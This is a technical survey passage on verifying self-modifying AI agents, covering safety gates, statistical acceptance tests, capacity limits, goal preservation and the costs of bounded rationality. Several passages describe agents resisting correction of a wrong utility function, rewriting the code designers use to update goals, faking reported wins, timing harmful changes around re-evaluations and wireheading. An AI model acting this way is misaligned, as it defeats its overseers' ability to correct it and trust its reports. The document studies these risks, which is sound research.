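Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, uses Rice's theorem to show that no program can determine, for every system that is safe now, whether it will still be safe after its next self-modification. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting automatic certificate of safety. This conclusion doesn't follow for particular systems and properties. If a fixed piece of code checks every schedule for double bookings before releasing it, the scheduler will never double-book, however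 much its search routine changes.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no program can decide for every AI model whether it is aligned. They propose building models from operations that designers have already proved aligned, and requiring that each model always stops.

### How many improvements a proof-based gate misses

If an automatic check accepts a self-modification only with a valid proof that it is an improvement, and the check's axioms are true, then every modification it accepts is an improvement. Moser and colleagues showed that such a check also misses infinitely many improvements.

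Suppose the check missed only finitely many improvements. A program could then list every improvement by working through all possible proofs and adding the missed cases from a fixed list. Take a program *q* that outputs 1. It improves on *p* exactly when *p* never outputs 1, so the pair would eventually appear on the list in exactly that case. You could then find out whether any program *p* ever outputs 1 by running *p* while watching the list, since either *p* would output 1 or the pair would appear. This would solve a version of the halting problem, which is impossible.

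The argument applies to every sound automatic gate, whether or not it uses proofs.

Missing infinitely many improvements may matter less than it sounds, because with this simple score, the current agent runs forever on the test input in every missed case. If the current agent stops with the wrong answer and the candidate stops with the right one, a record of the two runs proves the improvement. A score that covers every possible input is harder to handle, because a new routine may never double-book on any job list even though no proof of this exists. The gate could then reject the new routine even when the current one has an obvious fault.

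Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine must ignore improvements it can't prove, and replies that people can't do much about them either. He also considers Rice's theorem irrelevant to a machine that will face a limited number of events in its lifetime. Such limits do make a difference, but they have to be built into the check in advance.

### What limits restore

Let the bounded score *J*_T(*p*) be 1 if *p* outputs 1 within *T* steps, and 0 otherwise. A gate can calculate this score by running *p* for *T* steps. Theorem 3 also limits the number of proposals to *B* and the time for generating each proposal to *T*_E steps. The gate then works as follows:

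1. Run the current program for at most *T* steps and record its bounded score.
2. Ask the proposer for a candidate. If none arrives within *T*_E steps, move on to the next proposal.
3. Run the candidate for at most *T* steps. If its bounded score is higher than the current program's, return it and stop.
4. After *B* proposals, stop and report that there was no improvement.

This gate returns only candidates that raise the bounded score. If all *B* proposals arrive on time and at least one raises the score, the gate returns the first one that does, which may not be the best.

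The whole procedure takes at most about *T* + *B*(*T*_E + *T*) steps. Suppose the scheduler allows 100,000 steps for running a routine and 50,000 for generating one. Testing five candidates then takes up to 850,000 steps, which leaves 150,000 of its million steps for that day's schedule. The limits can vary between cases, as long as the gate can compute them before it starts.

The diagonal construction no longer works because the candidate runs out of time. To do the opposite of the gate's decision, the candidate has to run the gate, which in turn has to run the candidate. If the candidate finished within *T* steps, the gate inside it would have finished sooner. But that gate would have had to run the candidate to the end, so the candidate would have to finish before itself. The candidate therefore exceeds its limit and gets a bounded score of 0, and the gate correctly rejects it. Given more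 time, the candidate would have output 1, so the gate still misses a true improvement, although the bounded score doesn't count it as one.

A candidate can't avoid this by finding a quicker way to predict the gate, because the gate's decision depends on what the candidate does within *T* steps. But this protection holds only if the gate runs each candidate. If the gate instead makes a quick prediction from the code alone, a candidate may have time to run the gate and then do the opposite of what it predicts. A gate that is much faster than the programs it checks therefore can't be both sound and complete, even for the bounded score.

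Moser and colleagues extended the result to agents that interact with an environment. The number of steps, actions and observations must be finite, and the agent must have a time limit for each step. Transition probabilities and rewards must be computable fractions, because no program can always determine whether two real numbers are equal. Checking every case can still take a long time. Moser and colleagues also formalized Theorems 1 to 3 in Lean.

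Current self-improving systems work within similar limits, although they usually test samples of behaviour. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with coding benchmarks because, in practice, nobody can prove that most changes to such a system are beneficial. A new testing tool, for example, may help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another. The agent edits its own code, and the system keeps every version that runs and can still edit code, usually picking high-scoring versions to modify next. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) requires statistical evidence for each change and limits the total risk of error over many changes.

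An agent that scores higher on a benchmark isn't necessarily better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found this mismatch in coding agents. They got better results with less computing time by judging each agent on its descendants' benchmark scores.

### Drift over three accepted changes

Theorem 3 covers only a single change. Over a series of changes, the bounded score can rise every time while the true score falls. Moser and colleagues proved this with programs that never examine the gate or try to deceive it.

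Suppose a program has six tasks, and its true score is the number it eventually gets right. The gate counts only the tasks it gets right within *T* steps. The original program solves all six but waits *T* + 1 steps before each answer, so its bounded score is 0. Each new version answers one more task immediately and gets one more task wrong.

| Program | Right within the limit | Right but too slow | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
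|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After one change | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After two changes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After three changes | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three changes, and each decision is correct by its own measure. That measure doesn't count the three lost answers because they always arrived after the time limit. In the workshop, the scheduler might replace slow methods that handle every kind of job with fast ones that handle only half the kinds.

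This kind of drift can't take the true score below the bounded score, because any task that a program solves within the limit also counts towards its true score. Once the two scores are equal, as they are after three changes, any further rise in the bounded score guarantees that the true score is higher than it was at that point. But this holds only if the true score counts the same tasks as the gate. If it also counts tasks that the gate never tests, a program can keep getting worse at those while its bounded score rises.

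### Checking again with a larger budget

Moser and colleagues propose keeping the budget for each change small and occasionally re-evaluating the agent with a larger one. If the re-evaluation allows a little more than *T* + 1 steps for each task, the slow answers count again, and the original program beats its third successor by 6 to 3. Re-evaluating after every tenth change with a budget ten times larger would only double the total testing time. The designers also need to keep the earlier versions so that they can reverse any loss the re-evaluation reveals.

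The larger budget fails in the same way when the delay is longer. If the original program waits for 100*T* steps before each answer, a re-evaluation that stops after 10*T* steps will miss the loss. Gumbau Mezquita generalises the problem to any bounded check that doesn't reject correct evidence. For each such check, some series of changes passes at every stage while the system keeps violating the property that the check is supposed to protect.

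Designers can also re-evaluate the gate. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses reviewer models to help judge new versions of a coding agent. A new reviewer can periodically replace the current one, but only if it scores higher on a fixed set of examples with known correct labels. The system then deletes all scores that depended on the old reviewer. On the DeepSWE coding benchmark, the resulting agent solved 82.1% of tasks not used in the search, compared with 75.0% for a version whose evaluation never changed.

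If every reviewer's measured score is within η of its true score on such examples, a replacement can be at most 2η worse than the old reviewer, although small losses may add up over many replacements. The labelled examples don't change, so they can't reveal a decline in anything they leave out.

A proposer might also learn when the re-evaluations happen. It could make harmful changes just after one and restore the lost abilities just before the next. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast drift can grow if the proposer adapts to the schedule this way.

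## Limits on error and growth over many self-modifications

A gate that is rarely wrong will still let through a bad change if it makes enough decisions. If each change carries an independent 0.1% chance of a bad acceptance, the chance of at least one is about 63% over 1,000 changes and more than 99.9% over 10,000.

Designers can instead make the permitted error shrink as the series goes on. If the chance of a bad acceptance at change *n* is at most 0.01/*n*², the allowances add up to

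0.01 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = 0.01 × π²/6 ≈ 0.016

The chance of ever accepting a bad change is then at most about 1.6%, however long the series. The changes don't have to be independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. But the hundredth change gets an allowance of only one in a million, so accepting it requires much stronger evidence.

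### Tests that share one error allowance

Wu and colleagues base their statistical version of the Gödel machine on such a series. The designers choose a total chance of error, such as 5%, and divide it among all future tests. In one schedule, test number *k* gets 0.05/(*k*(*k* + 1)), and these shares add up to exactly 5%. A failed or interrupted test still uses up its share, because otherwise the agent could keep restarting the count until a bad change passed by luck.

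One of their tests works like a series of bets. The gate starts with a wealth of 1. For each randomly chosen task, it bets a fixed fraction of its current wealth that the new version will do better than the old one, then runs both. If the new version is no better, the wealth doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. A gate with a 1% allowance can therefore accept the change as soon as its wealth reaches 100, and it can check after every task without invalidating the test.

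For a simpler test with a fixed number of tasks, the following number is enough:

*n* > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

Here μ is the true gain in average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the error allowance, and β is the chance of missing that gain. If μ is 0.05 and β is 10%, about 10,700 tasks are enough when α is 1%, and about 21,900 when α is one in a million. The hundredth test therefore needs only about twice as many tasks as the first. The size of the gain matters more, because halving it quadruples the number of tasks needed.

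In one experiment, an agent adjusted the settings of a numerical integration program over 40 rounds. When it adopted every candidate that did better on eight sampled tasks, 76.5% of 2,000 runs included a harmful change. When all the tests shared a single 5% allowance for error, no runs did. The final program also solved slightly more tasks, 77.7% instead of 75.8%, but the agent needed about nine times as many evaluations. Giving each test its own 5% allowance also led to no harmful changes, and took fewer evaluations than the shared allowance.

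In a second set of simulations, the shared allowance cut the proportion of runs with a useless or harmful change from between 3% and 4% to at most 0.2%, but nearly all the changes it avoided had no effect. It also blocked more real improvements, so the agents ended with lower scores. For one small improvement, the chance of passing the test was 28.7% with a 5% allowance and 4.6% with the tenth share of the total. A constant allowance was therefore the better choice over 40 rounds, although it has no guarantee for a much longer series.

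Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds a larger agent around this kind of gate. Sengupta leaves open whether the statistical guarantees still hold given that the agent produces its own data and candidates. On 52 programming tasks, the added mechanisms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another. But these runs don't test the statistical gate for changes to the agent's prompts and tools, which Sengupta left out because it took too long.

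### When low risk and continued improvement conflict

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* asks whether a gate can keep its total risk limited without eventually blocking nearly everything. Let δₙ be the chance that it accepts candidate *n* if that candidate is unsafe, and TPRₙ (the true positive rate) the chance that it accepts the candidate if it is safe. The paper sets two conditions:

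- The sum of all the δₙ is finite.
- The sum of all the TPRₙ is infinite.

The first condition requires only that the total be finite, but designers also need it to be small. If the total were 5, an agent that kept proposing unsafe changes would almost certainly get one accepted.

The conditions can conflict if the gate judges candidates by features that don't fully separate safe ones from unsafe ones. Any rule that accepts some of the safe candidates then also accepts some unsafe ones. The paper expresses this as

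TPRₙ ≤ *C* × δₙ^β

where *C* and β depend on how much the two groups overlap, and β is less than 1. If δₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/*n*^*p* for some *p* greater than 1, and the overlap is large enough in a precise sense, the right-hand side has a finite sum. The second condition then fails.

For example, suppose the gate gives each candidate a score, and the scores of safe and unsafe candidates follow two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. The table shows the best result any gate can achieve when a total error allowance of 1 is spread evenly over the series.

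| Candidates | Allowance for each | Share of safe candidates accepted | Expected acceptances if all are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9.2% | 9 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.33% | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0087% | 87 |

With an allowance of 0.01/*n*², the same calculation gives about 0.25 expected acceptances over an endless series, so such a gate would probably never accept anything.

The impossibility result doesn't cover every schedule. If δₙ shrinks as slowly as 1/(*n* ln² *n*), its sum is still finite, and the best gate may meet both conditions. The result also assumes that candidates vary continuously, as the weights of a neural network do. A patch to the scheduler's code is a discrete change, so the result may not apply to it.

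The most important assumption is that the gate never gets better evidence about its candidates. In the bell-curve example, running four times as many independent tests on each candidate would double the distance between the curves. A gate that tests later candidates more thoroughly can make fewer and fewer errors while still accepting a steady share of the safe ones. The extra testing grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, as the formula for the number of tasks shows. Wu and colleagues prove a similar limit on acceptances, but only for tests whose evidence has a fixed maximum strength. Even for tests of 512 yes-or-no observations, their bound on the expected number of acceptances is 2^512 times the total allowance, which is too large to matter in practice.

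### Staying close to a version known to be safe

The paper also describes a gate that meets both conditions. Suppose designers have checked a robot's controller in a fixed list of situations, and the robot always stays at least a distance *m* from every obstacle. Suppose also that changing the controller's parameters by a distance *x* moves the robot's path by at most *Lx*. Every controller within *m*/*L* of the original is then safe in those situations, and the gate accepts only these. To allow larger changes, the designers fully check a new version and measure distances from it instead.

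This gate also sorts candidates into two groups, so the impossibility theorem would apply to it if safe and unsafe candidates overlapped everywhere. The gate works because they don't overlap within *m*/*L* of the original, where every candidate has been proved safe. A trained classifier could also succeed if the agent could only propose changes within such a region.

Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, compared the two approaches on a simulated robot whose controller had 240 parameters. All 18 classifiers failed to meet the two conditions. One neural network accepted 42% of safe changes but also 37% of unsafe ones. However, most of the classifiers had a constant error rate, which breaks the first condition however small the rate is, so their failure does little to test the theorem.

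The distance gate accepted all 500 changes in its own test, and none were unsafe. But those changes were about thirty times smaller than the ones the classifiers judged. Its chance of accepting a change of the larger size was below one in a million. All 500 accepted versions were within 0.0073 of the original controller. The second condition counts only accepted changes, so a gate can satisfy it even if the agent never gets much better.

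Repeated full checks allow more progress. Over ten rounds, a simulated robot arm moved about 17 times the first permitted distance, and its average reward rose by 4.31 with no unsafe acceptances. When Scrivens added obstacles, one of five runs accepted 6 unsafe controllers in 400 checks. These runs used an estimated *L*, so they could not guarantee zero errors. Scrivens also calculated proven values of *L* for networks with up to 17,408 parameters, but at that size the proven value permits a distance more than 700 times smaller than the estimate does.

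The original paper tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model, with 147,456 adjustable parameters. A version counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was less than double the starting version's. All 50 random changes within the permitted distance were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 outside it.

Scrivens then fine-tuned a model with 7.6 billion parameters for 200 steps. The gate approved 79% of the steps without a full safety check. The model passed all 42 checks on the remaining steps, but those checks used only ten prompts. With fifty prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 checks, and the final model did not pass. The method can preserve only the kind of safety that the full check measures.

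### Capacity and the polynomial example

A gate's decisions can also all be correct on the available data and still leave the agent with too many ways to fit that data. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies this problem by dividing self-modification into five kinds. In the table, the scheduler has learned to predict which jobs will be late.

| Kind | What changes | Example |
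|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | How the agent learns | A new training method for the predictor |
| Representational | Which predictors it can choose from | A more complicated formula |
| Architectural | How its parts connect | A separate module for urgent jobs |
| Substrate | The machine and memory it runs on | A computer with less memory |
| Metacognitive | How it selects and approves changes | A new rule for choosing which changes to test |

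The capacity of a set of predictors is measured here by its VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of examples for which the set can produce every possible combination of labels.

In their example, the input is a number between −1 and 1, and the predictor outputs the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials of degree 1 can label two points in all four ways, but they change sign at most once, so they can't label three points plus, minus, plus. Their VC dimension is therefore 2, and for polynomials of degree up to *d* it is *d* + 1. With 100 training examples at different points, a polynomial of degree 99 can match any labels, even random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will predict new cases well.

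The agent in the example raises the degree whenever this increases its utility on the data it has. Without a cap, its capacity can grow indefinitely, even though each increase may look like an improvement. Switching training methods leaves the capacity unchanged.

Wang and colleagues consider the set of all predictors that the agent could reach by following its own rule for self-modification. They prove that learning guarantees still hold if and only if this set has a finite VC dimension. The guarantee is that some number of examples, which depends only on the desired accuracy and confidence, is enough to find a predictor close to the best in the set, whatever distribution the examples come from. Capping the VC dimension of each version separately isn't enough. A set with a single predictor has a VC dimension of zero, but an agent that could move through infinitely many such sets might be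 able to fit anything.

The proof mostly applies a classical theorem to this reachable set. The theorem concerns the worst possible distribution, and large neural networks often predict well even where such worst-case theory gives no guarantee. An agent that exceeds every cap therefore loses the guarantee but may still learn.

### The Two-Gate rule

To keep the guarantee, Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if it passes two tests:

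1. **Validation:** the new version's error rate on separate validation data is lower than the old version's by at least 2ε + τ.
2. **Capacity:** every predictor available after the change belongs to a set that the designers fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most *K*.

Here τ is the smallest improvement worth accepting. The designers choose ε so that, with high probability, the measured error rate of every predictor in the fixed set is within ε of its true error rate. The new version's true error rate may be up to ε higher than measured, and the old version's up to ε lower. The margin covers both errors and leaves a true improvement of at least τ.

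The probability of failure doesn't grow with the number of changes, because ε already covers every predictor the agent could reach. The agent can reuse the same validation data for each change, as long as nobody uses that data to choose the cap or the margins. Given enough training data, the final predictor is close to the best one available to the final version of the agent.

However, the margin can be large. Up to a constant factor, ε is √((*K* + ln(1/δ))/*n*), where *n* is the number of validation examples and δ is the permitted chance of failure. If the constant is 1, *K* = 10, *n* = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, a change must lower the measured error rate by more than 7 percentage points.

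The rule also limits the number of changes. If the initial error rate is 30%, the best possible is 10% and τ is one percentage point, the agent can make at most 20 changes. Any gate that requires a minimum gain from each change, on a score that has a maximum, will eventually stop accepting changes, so it can't meet the condition that it accept an unlimited number of them. This seems to be a fault in that condition more than in the gate.

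The revised paper is purely theoretical. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "Two-Gate" for a different rule. Its agent changes its own prompts, code and tools but not its language model. The rule's first test requires enough improvement on tasks the agent used to fail, and the second limits the average change on tasks it used to handle. Suppose the agent fails 20% of its tasks, and the second test allows an average change of 2 points on the others. Those changes could lower the overall score by 1.6 points, so the improvement on failed tasks must raise it by more than that, plus a margin for measurement error.

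With high probability, the gains this rule guarantees add up over a series of changes. But the rule has a ceiling on the success rate it can improve. If the allowed change is 2 points and the combined measurement error is 3 points, the ceiling is about 95%, so the rule can't approve further changes to an agent that already succeeds on 96% of tasks. Cai and colleagues raise the ceiling with another rule that measures each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the worst.

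### Whether a cap can be enforced

The VC dimension of a large agent is hard to calculate, so a real gate would need an upper bound that is easier to calculate. Wang and colleagues warn that such bounds may be far too high, and that capping each of the agent's parts separately may not limit what the parts can do together.

A limit on file size is one cap that a gate can check. A set of *N* predictors has a VC dimension of at most log₂ *N*. If the agent can change only a file of up to 1,000 bytes, it can reach at most about 2^8,000 predictors, so the VC dimension can't exceed 8,000. This bound holds only if the file doesn't load new material from the internet or a growing memory, which would let the agent reach more predictors.

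Such a cap is easy to enforce but may not be very useful. By the same rough formula, even with a million validation examples, the measured improvement would have to be about 18 percentage points. For a neural network with 7.6 billion parameters of 16 bits each, the size limit gives a VC dimension of up to about 120 billion, which is too large for any realistic validation set. A file-size cap therefore makes most sense when the agent can change only a short program or prompt around a fixed model.

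Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that capacity also affects whether people can correct an agent. An agent whose capacity is too large for the number of corrections it receives may learn each one as an isolated exception and otherwise behave as before. They recommend two-gate rules for this reason too, along with tests of how much a small set of corrections changes the agent's behaviour.

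Both tests would also have to be in the fixed core. The guarantee assumes the data are all independent samples from one unchanging distribution, and a self-modifying agent can easily break this assumption. For example, if the scheduler's new routine finishes jobs sooner, the workshop may start taking on more urgent work, and the old validation data will no longer represent the jobs it receives. Cai and colleagues allow for such shifts by subtracting their total size from the guaranteed gains, but this helps only if someone can bound that total.

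## What happens to the goals of a bounded agent that can change itself

Unless designers put an agent's goals in the fixed core, a self-modification can replace them. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them. One of these is to preserve their goals, because a successor with different goals would serve the present ones worse. A talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), gives the example of an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. It would then work against everything it used to want, so it has a strong reason to refuse the change. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) makes the same argument about a chess robot, which would resist being changed to value checkers as well because it would then play less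 chess.

Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent might have a goal that refers to its own stored utility function, such as keeping that function at zero for as long as possible. It might delete part of a very large utility function to save memory. Or it might give itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm it, and show that desire to an opponent as a deterrent. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* adds that a very poor system might accept payment for promoting a marketer's products. In each case the change serves the agent's present goals, so the argument doesn't imply that goals never change.

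### Whether dropping a goal is irrational

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day, and she doesn't press it. She paints on the first day and stops on the second, but by then she no longer has the goal, so she never neglects a goal she has.

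A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* replies that Marian is irrational at the moment she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and knows that her choice will prevent it. Another commenter distinguishes two kinds of preference. An agent that judges all future states by its current goals protects those goals, while an agent that judges each future state by the goals it will have at the time would like to switch immediately to goals that are very easy to achieve.

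The critic seems right about any agent that judges the future by its present goals. Southan replied that an AI system might well have such preferences, but that this is an extra assumption and doesn't follow from rationality alone. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow used decision theory to examine agents with randomly selected desires. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he still found a bias towards preserving those desires. A designer can avoid some of this dispute by specifying which goals the agent uses to judge its future.

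### Three ways to value a self-modification

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out the consequences of that choice. In their model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies the utility of each later step by another factor of γ, a number below 1, so the total is at most 1/(1 − γ). Self-modification does not directly raise or lower utility.

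| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge a future step | Policy it expects to follow later | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Current or future (the result is the same) | Wants to change its goals |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | Current | Doesn't care whether it changes itself |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Future | Makes only harmless changes |

Suppose an agent plays chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it type a command that makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent types the command, and its utility then no longer depends on how well it plays. Everitt and colleagues proved that always typing it is an optimal policy for such an agent, because it yields the maximum total utility, 1/(1 − γ).

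An ignorant agent predicts that it will keep playing the same way whatever it types, so a command that changes its utility function doesn't affect its calculations. It may type the command by accident, or damage its own circuits. A realistic agent predicts that a successor with the new utility function would have no reason to win and would lose games. It judges those losses by its current utility function, so it doesn't change that function.

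If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, then by the theorem every later policy it adopts acts just as well as the first, judged by the original utility function. An optimal agent wouldn't choose a successor that would act worse after an observation that might occur, because that choice would lower expected utility. The same reasoning applies to each successor's choice of the next policy. A later policy may still act badly in situations that the agent's earlier choices have ruled out.

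Hibbard's earlier result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) concerns an agent that changes itself only for a strict gain, while Everitt and colleagues cover agents that break ties in any way. They admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since they measure performance by the utility function that the agent maximises.

"Harmless" therefore means harmless as judged by that function. If the designers specified it wrongly, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant it to change as the agent learned more, the agent will have an incentive to stop learning. The agent may also remove a rule that makes it explore, because exploring usually lowers expected utility. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

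### Four kinds of imperfection

The theorem also assumes that the agent always finds the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens when it doesn't, or when its knowledge is slightly wrong. The paper measures the loss at step *t* as the utility an agent misses from that step onwards, with step *t* itself counted at full value.

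In the table, γ is 0.9 and ε, the size of the error, is 0.01. With these values, the most an agent can lose is 10, except in the last row.

| Imperfection | Upper bound on the loss | With these numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's choice is worth up to ε less than the best one | min(ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ)) | 0.01 at step 1, rising to 10 by step 67 |
| Its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 at any step |
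| Its probabilities for the next observation are wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 at any step |
| It discounts the future by γ when the correct factor is a larger γ\* | About (2γ\*^*h* − 1)/(1 − γ\*), where *h* is the number of steps in which the agent's discounting halves a reward's value | About 87 out of 100 at any step, if γ\* is 0.99 |

An agent with a slightly wrong utility function might see two actions as equally good when one is really worth 0.02 less. If it always picks the worse one, it loses 0.02 at every step, which adds up to 0.2 after discounting. Random errors don't cancel out, because the agent picks whatever looks best, including actions it has overrated. In one example with random errors, the average loss is a quarter of the worst case.

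Wrong beliefs can lose an agent more utility because one mistake may have permanent effects. In the worst case that Tětek and colleagues construct, a single bad observation reduces utility to zero from then on, and the agent underestimates the probability that its action will lead to such an observation.

The loss from impatience can be very large. Suppose an agent must choose between seven good days followed by nothing, and seven empty days followed by good days forever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the first option is worth 5.2 and the second 4.8, so the agent takes the seven good days. With the correct factor of 0.99, the options are worth 6.8 and 93.2.

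But self-modification does not worsen any of the three errors of knowledge. Everitt and colleagues' theorem guarantees that an agent that optimises perfectly chooses successors that do as well as possible by its own slightly wrong knowledge, so it keeps its original error. Self-modification can worsen errors of optimisation, because the agent can choose a successor that optimises less well than it does.

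### Sixty-six good days

The scheduler gives a simple example of the growing loss in the table's first row. Suppose a day with a good schedule is worth 1 and a day with the workshop idle is worth 0. The scheduler discounts by a factor of 0.9 a day, so a good schedule every day forever is worth 10. It reasons accurately enough that its choice is always worth at least 9.99.

Now suppose it adopts a plan in which each day's program installs the next day's. The first 66 programs produce good schedules, and every program after that leaves the workshop idle. From the first morning's point of view, the idle days are so far off that they reduce the plan's value by only

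0.9^66 × 10 ≈ 0.0096

This is within the permitted error of 0.01, so the scheduler may choose the plan. The loss from the same idle days is 0.097 on day 23, 0.98 on day 45 and 10 on day 67, when nothing of value remains.

In general, if the agent loses δ from step *t* onwards, that loss is worth γ^(*t*−1)δ when discounted to the start. The first choice was within ε of the best, so γ^(*t*−1)δ ≤ ε, and δ can be at most ε/γ^(*t*−1). With γ = 0.9, this limit rises by about 11% per step until it reaches the most the agent could lose.

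A scheduler that couldn't change itself and came within 0.01 of the best value every morning would never leave the workshop idle, because one idle day loses a full unit. Tětek and colleagues require the self-modifying agent to meet that standard only at the start, so the comparison partly assumes its result. This difference in requirements is realistic, though, because an agent that rewrites itself can remove the code that applied the standard.

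More accurate reasoning delays the failure only slightly. If the permitted error is ten times smaller, the scheduler can still choose a plan that fails after 88 days, up from 66. Discounting the future less delays the failure much longer, to 917 days with γ = 0.99 and the original error.

These limits are also averages over what might happen. Suppose the first observation has a 0.1% chance of being a rare signal. The scheduler might choose a successor that works well after any other observation but leaves the workshop idle permanently if the signal appears. That would lose 9 from the second day onwards, but the expected loss is 0.009, so the plan is within the limits.

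If the workshop's owners valued the future as little as the scheduler does, they would have no complaint, because the plan loses less than 0.01 by that standard. But designers often discount the future only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and that they don't expect every such agent to do this badly. An agent whose errors were random might rarely come across a plan like this one.

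### Maximising, satisficing and meliorizing

An imperfect optimiser still needs a rule for deciding when a plan or a successor is good enough. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper on tiling agents considers three such rules:

- A **maximiser** takes the best of all possible options.
- A **satisficer** takes any option that reaches a preset standard.
- A **meliorizer** has a current plan and switches whenever it finds a better one.

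Suppose the scheduler's current routine is worth 5, and its search turns up replacements worth 6, 7 and 9, in that order. A maximiser has to examine every possible routine before choosing, which would take far more than a million steps. A satisficer with a standard of 6 accepts the first replacement and stops looking, while one with a standard of 10 accepts none of them. A meliorizer takes each replacement in turn and ends with the one worth 9, as long as every switch leaves it able to keep searching.

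Asking for the best decision given the agent's limits brings back the regress of metareasoning. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) avoids this regress by requiring that a bounded agent be unable to reason about its own constraints. A bounded reflective agent can reason about its constraints, so this solution doesn't help it.

Satisficing avoids the search for the best option, but it weakens the argument for goal preservation, because a successor with different goals can meet the standard if it happens to serve the present goals well enough. The 66-day plan also meets any standard up to 9.99.

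Meliorizing looks safer because the agent never knowingly accepts a loss, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff object to it with the example of an asteroid. If the agent's current plan is to do nothing about the asteroid, any plan that leaves people slightly better off counts as an improvement. The agent may carry out such a plan at once and so rule out a much better one that a longer search would have found.

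Schmidhuber's Gödel machine avoids this mistake in principle, because it switches only if switching is better than continuing to search. In the asteroid case, the machine would compare the weak plan with the chance of finding a better one before the impact. But a bounded agent can only estimate what its own search will find.

Even a perfect comparison doesn't correct the discounting. The scheduler would value a program that earned 0.9 every day forever at 9, and it values the 66-day plan at 9.99. A meliorizer would switch to the 66-day plan, and so would a maximiser that had only these two options.

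### Which limits are dangerous to combine with self-modification

A limit on computation, which is what defines a bounded agent, is the most dangerous limit in Tětek and colleagues' analysis, because an agent that runs out of steps chooses options slightly worse than the best. The danger comes from combining this limit with heavy discounting of the future and with changes that nobody reviews afterwards. Designers can alter either of those two conditions.

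Tětek and colleagues proved that the loss stays below ε at any point where the agent still meets its original standard. A gate could therefore require each successor to meet that standard on every day it runs, instead of checking only the discounted total from today. The gate could also add up scores over a fixed period without discounting. Over 100 days, the 66-day plan would score 66, while a scheduler that always works would score 100. However, a plan that failed on day 101 would still pass.

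Telling the agent that its reasoning is imperfect may not help. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether this would make it more reluctant to change itself, but they note that its reasoning about its own errors would contain errors of the same size.

An agent with a missing or inaccurate self-model may optimise perfectly and still disable itself, because it doesn't predict that its actions will change how it behaves later. Designers who can't give an agent an accurate model of its own modifications would do better not to let it modify itself.

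An agent with a wrong utility function can protect the error from correction if it is free to modify itself, though this freedom doesn't increase the error. A realistic agent that can rewrite the code its designers would use to update its goals has a reason to do so. That code therefore belongs in the fixed core, even when the agent may freely rewrite its search routines.

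## Designs that fix some parts and let others change

The strictest designs fix the whole agent, so it can't change anything about how it reasons. Others fix as little as a test suite and a time limit.

### Known algorithms and no self-improvement

Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes this option, which comes from Yudkowsky. The agent consists of algorithms that people understand, does not extensively modify itself, and gets its power from hardware. For example, it might run something like deep learning on one of the largest commercial computing clusters while people continuously monitor its processes and the problems it works on. The scheduler would qualify if it had no proposer and its owners improved its schedules only by giving it more steps.

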